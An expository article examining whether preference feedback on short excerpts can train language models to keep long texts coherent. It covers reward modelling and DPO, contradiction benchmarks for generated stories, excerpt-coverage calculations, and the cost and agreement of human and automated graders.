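# Whether feedback on short excerpts can teach long-horizon coherence

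## How models learn from judgments, and three kinds of short feedback

Long-horizon coherence means that a long piece of work is consistent from beginning to end. For example, the last chapter of a novel fits the first, and the hundredth edit to a program does not undo the third. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behavior from judgments. A person or another model picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs like that one more likely. Most of the judged outputs have been short, from a sentence to a page or two, but people now use these models to write reports and novels and to do software tasks with hundreds of steps. Whether judgments of short pieces can teach a model to keep a long work coherent depends on how training turns a judgment into a change in the model, and on how much of the work the judge could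 see.

### From a comparison to a changed model

A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model learns to imitate good example answers, then writes two answers to the same prompt. A rater picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next output.

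*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA gathered 40,476 comparisons. Annotators read a conversation of at most 2,000 words and two candidate replies to its last message. They picked one of six grades, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, or rejected both, and added a sentence or two of justification. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three grades that agreed best and averaged them, but discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. A justification might point to a particular line, but the grade covers the reply as a whole.

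To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write a for the score of answer A and b for the score of answer B. Then:

P(rater prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the larger penalty shifts the scores further. *From Approximation to Emergence*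 (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an early family of chat models, the reward model takes in the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the response, and returns one score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that developers usually read that score at the response's last token, so a response gets one score whether it is ten words long or a thousand.

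Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood at the start of this phase. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. (If raters only ever compared short answers, that region contains short answers.)

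Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They showed that under the best policy for this objective, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the developer can put the ratios into the formula and train the policy on the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Direct preference optimization and training with a reward model use the same data, so neither gets any information from raters' choices about a fault the raters could not see.

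### Coherence, horizon and where the score goes

Linguists and computer scientists distinguish two levels of coherence. Petersen, Simonsen and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities*, describe local coherence as a matter of neighboring stretches of text, which researchers can measure by, for instance, checking whether adjacent sentences mention the same people and things. Global coherence depends on relations between stretches that lie far apart. A text can have the local kind without the global:

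> Ana's only brother died before she was born. She grew up in a quiet house with her parents and many books. The books made her want to travel, and at twenty she moved to Lisbon. She called her brother from there every Sunday.

Each sentence picks up something from the one before (Ana, the books, Lisbon), and any two neighbors read well together, but the first and last sentences cannot both be true. Automatic measures of text quality can also miss this kind of fault, according to *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), which lists contradiction, broken cause and effect, and disconnected topics among the global failures of locally fluent text. To be globally coherent, a long work must also follow a plan to its end. A detective story that never names the murderer fails to do this even if it contains no contradictions.

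Local coherence still matters. Petersen and colleagues cite earlier work that treats it as a prerequisite for global coherence, so training that improves only the connections between sentences may still teach a skill that global coherence requires.

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps or segments between its start and its end. A cookbook of 300 unrelated recipes has a short horizon despite its length, shorter than that of a twenty-line proof in which each line uses the one before. An agent is a model that acts by issuing commands and reading the results. Its steps are its actions, and its trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations. The sequence of segments in a text is also called a trajectory.

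Outcome feedback scores only the final result of a trajectory, while process feedback scores steps or segments along the way. When the result is a long text, a single outcome score is whole-document feedback. A contradiction between chapters 2 and 58 of a sixty-chapter novel can lower this score, but the score doesn't show which chapter is at fault. Determining that during training is the problem of credit assignment.

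*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) argues for process feedback in long-form writing because scores for whole documents are sparse and make it hard for a model to locate its own errors. The paper contrasts writing with mathematical reasoning, in which only the final answer earns a direct reward. It describes a document as a chain of segments, each a complete unit that a judge can assess independently, and so treats the paragraph as the natural unit for training. But Ana's fourth sentence passes if a judge assesses it independently. Process feedback narrows the search for an error, but the judge of a segment still needs to know something about the other segments to notice the error.

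### Three kinds of short feedback

People use "short feedback" for three different arrangements. The first, isolated excerpt feedback, is a judgment of a passage by a rater who sees nothing else of the work. For example, a rater might compare two versions of page 212 of a novel without seeing any other page. RLHF used this kind of feedback early on. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment responds to actions, describes the field's typical data as preferences between pairs of trajectory segments and traces the practice to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which raters compared short video clips. The rater marks one segment as better or calls them equal, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before.

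With in-context segment feedback, the rater judges one part while seeing the surrounding text or a summary of that text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to summarize novels by summarizing short passages, then summarizing those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Labelers compared two candidate summaries for one of these steps at a time. A passage from deep in a book may make little sense alone, so the researchers supplied summaries of earlier passages as context.

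Short-task feedback is a judgment of a complete but short output, used to train a model that will later produce long ones. Most of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected are of this kind. For example, a user asks for help with a piece of code, and the rater compares two finished replies. Replies to coding questions averaged 2,101 characters. The boundary of this category is not exact, because a chat reply is both a finished answer and one segment of a conversation whose earlier turns the rater can read.

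Ana's story shows why the answer to the title question may differ among the three kinds of feedback. If one version of its last sentence has Ana telephone her brother and another has her telephone her mother, a rater who sees only that sentence can't use coherence to choose between them, so the choices of many raters should split about evenly. Under Bradley–Terry, an even split means a score difference of zero, and more ratings would only make that estimate more precise.

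If raters also see the first three sentences and 95 in 100 choose the mother, the fitted difference becomes the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9, which is a strong signal. That signal depends entirely on what the context contains. If, instead of the three sentences, raters saw a summary saying that Ana loved books and moved to Lisbon at twenty, they would be back to guessing. Context also tends to include only earlier text. A rater judging chapter 3 as it appears cannot tell whether its locked drawer will matter in chapter 40. In the book-summary project, Wu and colleagues treated each summary as its own training episode and passed no reward from one to another, so an early summary got no credit for improving a later one.

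Short-task feedback has no such blind spot within the short task. A rater who reads all four sentences can catch the contradiction, and the model may learn something general from that feedback, such as checking a new statement against earlier ones. It is uncertain whether a habit learned over four sentences, or four hundred words, holds over four hundred pages. Finding out requires an experiment, since inspecting the rating form can't settle the question.

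Meta's *Llama 2* gives some reason for doubt. The comparisons Meta collected averaged 3.9 turns of dialogue, and the reward model received the earlier turns as input, yet the first chat models tended to forget an opening instruction, such as to play a public figure, after a few turns. Meta fixed this by attaching the instruction to every user message, sampling replies that obeyed it, and then deleting the instruction from all but the first turn before training on the conversation. The company did not trace the forgetting to its preference data, and the models were weak by present standards, so the episode is only suggestive. But it does show that a policy can fail to keep to earlier context even when the reward model's input includes that context.

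### Why the judged outputs have been short

Comparisons take time because raters have to read two texts. Wu and colleagues estimated that judgments of book summaries would cost over 50 times as much per data point if they came from people who had read the whole book. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says pairwise comparisons are popular because they are simple and fit easily with models of choice, and it lists time pressure among raters' working conditions.

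The models were also a limit. The GPT-3 models in the book project could take in only 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, at once. Wang and colleagues observe that early preference datasets typically used simple prompts because the language models of the time could do little more. Developers also reuse one another's data. For Llama 2, Meta combined its own comparisons with seven public datasets, so its training data included the short answers in those older collections.

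Tests of reward models have used the same scale. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, contains only single-turn tasks in its main set. It left out the second turns of two-turn conversations from another test, partly because reward models had not trained on whole conversations that differ from each other. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) covers answers to questions about videos. Training data has grown longer, slowly in the human comparisons behind *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and more quickly in synthetic sets such as *PIKA* (2025). *RMGAP* (2026), a recent benchmark of stylistic preferences, includes writing tasks of more than a thousand tokens.

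| Source | What was judged | Mean length of a response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama 2* | OpenAI's summary comparisons | 35 tokens |
| *Llama 2* | Anthropic's "helpful" dialogues | 88 tokens |
| *Llama 2* | all 2.9 million comparisons | 217 tokens |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Meta's own comparisons | 284 tokens |
| *RewardBench* | preferred answers in one length-matched chat subset | about 1,790 characters |
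| Wang and colleagues | all replies | 1,695 characters |
| *VideoRewardBench* | preferred answers | 103 words |
| *PIKA* | preferred synthetic answers | 5,343 characters |
| *RMGAP* | safety answers | 412 tokens |
| *RMGAP* | writing answers | 1,454 tokens |

An English token averages about four characters, so the character counts for *RewardBench* and for Wang and colleagues come to somewhat over 400 tokens. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-form RewardBench* that texts in existing benchmarks range from tens to hundreds of tokens, and they built a longer benchmark in response. Its preferred answers average 3,208 tokens, though mathematical solutions raise that average. Those for writing tasks average 2,779 tokens, or about 2,000 words, so an 80,000-word novel is nearly forty times as long.

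## Where long texts lose coherence, and what an excerpt shows of it

A rater who reads 2,000 words of a long story will usually catch a contradiction only if both conflicting passages fall within that excerpt. How often that happens depends on how far apart the passages are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured that distance in *Lost in Stories* with ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for contradictions in stories that language models write.

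### The benchmark and its checker

ConStory-Bench has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The researchers took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn each into a prompt. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. One prompt is for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late delivery.

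The benchmark sorts errors into five classes, which divide into 19 subtypes:

- Timeline and plot: dates or durations conflict, a character is in two places at once, an event has no cause, or the story drops a plot line.
- Characterization: a character forgets an important event, knows something they could not know, or gains or loses a skill without explanation.
- World-building: the story breaks its own rules of magic or society, or a city moves.
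- Factual detail: a name, a number or someone's appearance changes.
- Narrative style: the point of view, tone or style shifts for no reason.

In one story, a character called Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph and emerald eyes in the seventeenth.

To find such errors, o4-mini reads each story with separate instructions for each class of error and extracts passages that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records its reasoning, the exact quotations with their positions, and the type of error in a standard format. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words in each story, averaged over a model's stories. An 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2.5.

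According to *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a paper on memory for long-form writing, the official score counts each subtype of error at most once per story. If five characters change eye color in the same story, that adds only one error.

The checker also missed 450 of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories, though professional novelists missed far more. About 88% of its reports were correct. If it does equally well on errors that models make on their own, the true error rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones.

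### How many errors models make

| Model | Mean story length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
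| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

These figures come from Li and colleagues. The checker found about one error per eleven stories by GPT-5-Reasoning and about one per three stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models with scores above 3 also wrote far less than the prompts asked for, which distorts their scores because one error in a 500-word story counts as 20 per 10,000 words. A model can also avoid errors by writing a short story that leaves the plot unfinished. The researchers therefore also rank models by the length of each story divided by one plus its number of errors, which places an error-free story of 8,000 words above an error-free story of 800.

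All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran newer models on 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker. When each model wrote from a single prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.067, GPT-5.4 0.193, Claude Opus 4.7 0.199 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.520. Because the checker changed, these scores are not exactly comparable with the older ones. If GPT-5.5 wrote about 9,000 words each time, its score amounts to two or three errors across all 38 stories. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, kept the official checker and found no errors in 20 stories, averaging about 4,100 words, by the small model GPT-5.4-nano. With samples this small, one error can move a score by more than 0.1, but the best systems clearly already make few detectable errors in stories of this length.

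Which errors are detectable, though, depends heavily on the checker. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with revised instructions, and counted every contradiction as well as every subtype. In stories of about 9,700 words that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go, the judge found 5.4 subtypes and 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words. The instructions matter as much as the judge. The revised instructions limited the judge to errors that came after a marker in the story. When the researchers left the marker out, the judge found about 38% of the errors they had confirmed by hand, compared with 91% when the marker covered every chapter.

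Some of those eight contradictions are probably false positives or duplicates. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, and the judge reported a quarter of them as contradictions of the type it was checking for. When they inserted real contradictions, the judge reported each one under about four subtypes on average. The eight reports may therefore come from two or three distinct faults, which is still many more than the official checker finds.

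### Errors as stories grow

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors rises roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and a looser 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Proportional growth is a better result than it may seem. The ninth thousand words of a story have eight times as much earlier text to contradict as the second thousand, yet they add about the same number of errors. (The official count may hide some growth, since it cannot exceed 19 per story.)

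Contradictions are harder to count in texts longer than 10,000 words because judges stop listing all of them. In complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, Wan and Chen's judge reported an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story. They suspected that it was overlooking more in the longer stories, so they had it read each story in full but report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words. With this method, the error rate hardly rose with length in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using their memory system, from 6.8 contradictions per 10,000 words at the shortest length to 7.2 at 100,000 words.

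A judge with the whole text can find contradictions between statements that are very far apart. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with about 101,000 words between the conflicting statements, and the judge flagged all of them. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the judge may still miss subtler errors.

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked when the first contradiction appeared in interactive stories. Models continued each story for up to 20 steps, with a simulated player choosing an action at each one. Stopping at step 10 would have missed 36.9% of the first contradictions in a group of Qwen models, most of them from 2024, and 56.1% in a group of frontier models. The stronger models tended to fail later, so a short test misses a larger share of their failures. Some rarely failed at all. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.0 out of 100 for consistency,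 which is the estimated share of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps.

### The chance that an excerpt contains both halves

For each contradiction in ConStory-Bench, the checker records where the story establishes a fact and where it contradicts that fact. Li and colleagues express the gap as a percentage of the story's length. The average gap is widest for contradictions about geography, at 31.0%, and the narrowest they report is 4.7%, for confusions of perspective.

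In a 9,000-word story, a 31% gap is 2,790 words. No 1,000-word excerpt can contain both passages, however carefully someone chooses it. A 3,000-word excerpt can, but it has to start in the right place. Write N for the length of the story, L for the length of the excerpt and g for the gap, all in words. A random excerpt can start at any of about N − L positions. It contains both passages only if it starts before the first one and late enough to reach the second, which leaves L − g positions. So, for passages that aren't too close to either end of the story:

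P(both passages in the excerpt) = (L − g) / (N − L) = (3,000 − 2,790) / (9,000 − 3,000) = 3.5%

Reading in two places is more efficient. Two random 1,000-word excerpts contain one passage each about 3.1% of the time and require two thirds as much reading.

A developer could instead cut the whole story into pieces and collect a rating for each one. If the cuts fall at random relative to the errors, an error's two passages, g words apart, land in the same L-word piece with probability 1 − g/L, or never if g is greater than L. For a perspective error, the gap is 423 words, so 1,000-word pieces keep both passages together about 58% of the time.

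| Type of contradiction | Average gap | Gap in a 9,000-word story | Both in one 1,000-word piece | Both in one 3,000-word piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,790 words | 0% | 7% |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7% | 2,673 words | 0% | 11% |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,286 words | 0% | 24% |
| Quantities | 23.8% | 2,142 words | 0% | 29% |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4% | 2,106 words | 0% | 30% |
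| Names | 23.3% | 2,097 words | 0% | 30% |
| Perspective | 4.7% | 423 words | 58% | 86% |

The percentages in the last two columns are calculated as if every gap were average, but real gaps vary. Suppose half of all geographical contradictions are 2% of the story apart and the other half 60%. The average is still 31%, but 1,000-word pieces keep both passages together for 82% of the close pairs, or 41% of all pairs, instead of none. The table gives minimums, because variation can only raise these figures. Once a pair is too far apart to fit in one piece, moving it further apart can't make it less visible. A fairly short excerpt could reveal the contradiction about Dorian's eyes, where the two passages are eleven paragraphs apart.

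Gaps also differ between models. The average gap for dates and seasons was 47.7% in stories by GPT-5-Reasoning and 19.0% in those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For characters' memories, it ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Some averages come from very few cases. GPT-5-Reasoning's reported error rate implies only about five world-building errors in nearly 2,000 stories, so its average gap of 0.8% for broken rules means little.

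The gaps were all measured in English-language fiction, and the checker counts deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending, as errors. Li and colleagues name technical documentation and academic writing as other fields where consistency matters. The same formulas apply in those fields, but the gaps may be quite different. For example, a report that gives one figure in its opening summary and another in its last chapter has a gap of nearly 100%.

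### Failures an excerpt can and cannot show

Raters can see a fault in an excerpt if the evidence is nearby, such as a narrator who switches from "I" to "she" within a paragraph, a joke in the middle of a funeral, or the same description twice on a page. They can also catch an error that contradicts something they already know. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a lady in Victorian London posts on Instagram, which readers can recognize as an error without the previous chapter.

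Most errors of date, distance, age or memory come with no such clue and, like the last sentence of Ana's story, read well on their own. Abandoned plot lines are even harder to detect, because there is no second passage that conflicts with the first. Only someone who has read the rest of the story can know that nothing in it resolves the plot line. Likewise, a page from the middle of a story doesn't show whether the story has an ending. An excerpt from the end can show that the text stops in mid-scene, but not that the mystery from chapter 2 was dropped.

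Style errors, the kind that excerpts show best, are a small share of the errors current models make. In single-call stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, Wan and Chen's judge detected 8.0 errors per 10,000 words, of which 0.03 were in style, 3.1 in timeline and plot, and 2.5 in factual details. Style was also a small part of the total in the older results, at 0.004 out of 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made more style errors, but they were still under 5% of its total.

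This is the pattern one would expect if feedback on short outputs had already removed most of the faults visible on a page, but it doesn't prove that feedback did so. Models also learn to keep a steady point of view by predicting well-edited text, and a steady point of view may be easier to maintain than a consistent timeline. In either case, few style errors would remain for further ratings of isolated excerpts to correct.

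Contradictions between distant passages do leave one local trace, higher entropy in the model's predictions, but a reader can't see it. Entropy measures how widely those predictions spread over possible next tokens. In stories by two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that entropy was 12% higher in the passages with errors than in the whole text for one model, and 19% higher for the other. A developer could use entropy to choose which passages to check, but checking them still requires the rest of the story.

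A story can also avoid contradictions because very little happens in it. Chen and colleagues scored meaningful development separately from consistency, and found that one can improve while the other gets worse. When a separate agent controlled each character, frontier models scored 14.6 points higher on development and 2.7 points lower on consistency than when a single agent controlled all the characters. An excerpt is also a poor guide to development, since a quiet scene may be a pause in a good plot or part of a story in which little ever happens.

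### What a summary or a list of facts restores

With in-context segment feedback, the rater sees a substitute for the missing text, such as a running summary that a model rewrites after every chapter or a list of facts that it edits entry by entry. Wan and Chen compared these two as memory for a model writing a novel. They did not give them to raters, but a rater with the same summary would have the same gaps in knowledge as the model.

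In both versions, the model wrote each chapter from the original prompt, an outline of the whole book, and its memory of the chapters so far. The list covered past events, the current state of each character, and unresolved plot points, such as a planted clue. The model with the list could also search and reread earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
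| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, list | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, list | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well with a summary as with a list. The list was better for longer stories, although part of its advantage came from rereading. At 20,000 words, removing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tools for looking back raised contradictions from 8.4 to 9.8, while removing the list but keeping the tools raised them to 9.4. A rater who has only the list would lack the tools for looking back.

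The list helped most with exact facts about people. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100,000-word stories, the rate of changed names was 0.19 with the list and 0.75 with the summary, and the rates of changed appearances and false memories were about half as high with the list. The list didn't reduce geography errors, which stayed at 0.58. It recorded every open promise, but GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned plot elements at nearly the same rate at 100,000 words, 1.90 with the list and 1.94 with the summary.

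Summaries can lose facts by rewording them as well as by dropping them. In one fantasy story, a prophecy-stone sings in chapters 2 and 3. After several rewrites, the summary said that the stone hums and has never sung for the hero, and in chapter 8 it was described as singing for the first time since an event before chapter 2. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so there was room for the correct version. In another story, a Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave a date in February 1963.

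Errors like these can harm feedback more than missing information does. Suppose a rater compares two versions of chapter 38, one with the correct year, 1961, and one with 1963. A rater with no context has no reason to prefer either date, but the faulty summary gives the rater a reason to choose 1963, and training then makes the contradiction more likely.

A list can preserve mistakes as well as facts. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 onward. The judge flagged 15 contradictions in that story, compared with 6 in the version written with a summary. Lists also grow, and the final list for one 110,700-word story was about 18,500 words long. A rater would have to read the equivalent of a sixth of the book before starting the last chapter.

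A structured record of a story's world adds little for a model that can still read the whole story. When Chen and colleagues gave models such a record alongside the complete history, the frontier models' consistency changed by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, well within the margin of error.

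## What rating a long text costs, and how well people do it

A rater who reads a whole book doesn't need a summary or a list of facts, and could in principle catch a contradiction however far apart the two passages are, but reading a book takes a long time. In the OpenAI book project, Wu and colleagues found that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it.

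The labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in all three pairs, so they read the passage once for every three comparisons. This reduced the average time to about 1.8 minutes per comparison, including reading. The third comparison adds less information than the first two, because a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C.

The project's estimate that whole-book data would take over 50 times as long to collect uses a different baseline. It compares the 13 hours of reading and summarizing with one complete task on a part of the book, which generally took 10 to 15 minutes, whether the labeler wrote a summary or made a set of three comparisons.

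### What 1,000 hours of rating buys

Raters can make about 33,000 short comparisons in 1,000 hours, at 1.8 minutes each. If a developer instead wants them to compare pairs of generated novels, each as long as the books in the project, a rater has to read both novels, which takes 24 hours. In the same 1,000 hours, raters can make only 41 of these comparisons. Each one takes as long as 800 short comparisons and, at $20 an hour, costs $480 instead of 60 cents.

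Forty-one comparisons are far too few to train a reward model and barely enough to tell which of two models writes better novels. If raters preferred the new model's novel in 24 of the 41 pairs, or 59%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 74%, so the new model could easily be the worse one. With 33,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, but those comparisons cover only short passages.

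### How many errors readers catch

A person who reads every word may still miss most of the errors. Li and colleagues tested their checker on 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories written by a Qwen model. Two professional web novelists studied the benchmark's error types, read the stories, and recorded both conflicting passages for each error they noticed. According to the paper's text, they found 171 errors (17.1%), but its table gives an average of 138.5 per writer. The larger number may count errors that either writer found. The checker found 550 (55.0%).

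| Type of error | Found by a writer, on average | Found by the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characterization | 24% | 61% |
| Timeline and plot | 20% | 60% |
| World-building | 9% | 57% |
| Narrative style | 9% | 35% |
| Factual detail | 7% | 63% |

The writers did worst on factual details such as names, numbers and eye color, which readers easily forget. The checker, which doesn't rely on remembering details from earlier pages, did best on these.

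The writers' low pay and fast pace suggest that careful readers could do much better than 17%. The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. The benchmark's prompts request stories of at least 8,000 words. At that length, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take 107 hours, so either the stories were much shorter or the writers skimmed.

The errors were also artificial. A model planted them on request, and they may be easier or harder to notice than the contradictions it makes by accident. Only planted errors counted as correct, so a writer who reported a real but unplanted mistake was marked wrong. This may partly explain the writers' low precision (about a third of their reports matched no planted error). The result is therefore a fair estimate of what a developer gets from hurried, poorly paid readers, but not of how well people can do the task.

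### Expert grading of long work products

Better-paid graders have judged reports, spreadsheets and designs that take professionals hours or days to make. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts in each occupation to compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at typical wages, compared with 404 minutes and $361 for doing the task.

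Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Random choices without ties would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, and graders make independent mistakes at the same rate and never call ties, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. But three first reviews cost $258, over two thirds of the price of having a professional do the work.

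Judgments take much less time when the work is obviously bad. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video games, that had taken people 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version. Each decision took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

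That agreement is less impressive than it looks because the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could call a tie, they took 17.4 minutes and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They gave opposite answers only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the pass-or-fail question to drop as agents produce more complex work, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

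Graders agree more when they answer many narrow questions. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, splits the grading of each piece of work into about 71 criteria, such as whether a figure falls within a stated range. Three experts graded work on 50 of the tasks and agreed with one another on 99.8% of the criteria. An automated grader agreed with the experts on 96.2%, although it marked as met 7.1% of the criteria that the experts marked as unmet. The study used the more important criteria, most of which have factual answers, and this makes agreement easier.

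Grading against a list of criteria shifts the human work to preparation. An expert spent 3 to 8 hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the task and writing the criteria. An automated grader can then apply the list to any number of attempts. This suits a task whose correct result is known in advance. A list for a detective novel can require that the story name the murderer, but nobody can list beforehand every contradiction a new novel might contain. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed criteria and found that work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They used overall judgments by people instead, and in October 2025 they considered the systems of the time unable to do the grading.

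On open-ended work, automated graders agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, partly because people disagree so much. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which grades analyses of business cases, two people's scores fell within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and a person's score and an automated one did so 40% of the time. For long-form writing, *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.75 between human judges and the model that compares texts during training.

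| Source | What graders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement of automated grader with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | which summary of a book is better, after reading the book | nearly 80% | not tested |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | which piece of professional work is better | 71% | 66% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | whether a client would accept a project | 94.4% | not tested |
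| Mazeika and colleagues | which of two projects is better | 56.9% | not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | whether work meets one criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | a percentage score, within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues | which long text is better | not given | 75% |

These percentages use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. An average can also hide a bias. For example, the GPT-5-based automated grader in *GDPval* agreed less well with experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models.

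Some biases do no harm when training uses comparisons. A grader that takes the same number of points off every project, for example, still ranks them correctly. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven model graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. The models' marks were off by 13.9 to 48.1 points out of 100, nearly always because they were too severe. GPT-6 Sol averaged 48.1 points below the assistants. The models ranked the projects only moderately well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.74 between their marks and the assistants'.

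### Reading once for several judgments

The book project's labelers could save time by reading a passage once and comparing several summaries of it. Two generated novels share no text, so the saving is smaller. A rater who reads three novels in 36 hours can compare all three pairs, which takes 12 hours per comparison instead of 24. Raters can then make 81 comparisons in the 1,000 hours instead of 41.

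The saving is much larger if the candidates share most of their text. Suppose a rater reads the first 59 chapters of a sixty-chapter novel and then ten versions of the last one. At 12 minutes per chapter, this takes about 14 hours and yields 45 possible pairs, or about 18 minutes per pair. This is in-context segment feedback, and because the rater knows the full story, they can penalize a final chapter that contradicts chapter 2. However, 1,000 hours of rating covers only 72 novels, and all 45 comparisons for each novel concern its last chapter. Shared reading can also make ratings less independent, which Wu and colleagues noted as a drawback of their own method.

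*GDPval* may show a similar time saving for professional work. The 109 minutes are for an expert's first look at a task. The average over all comparisons was a little over an hour, probably because experts worked faster once they knew the task and its files.

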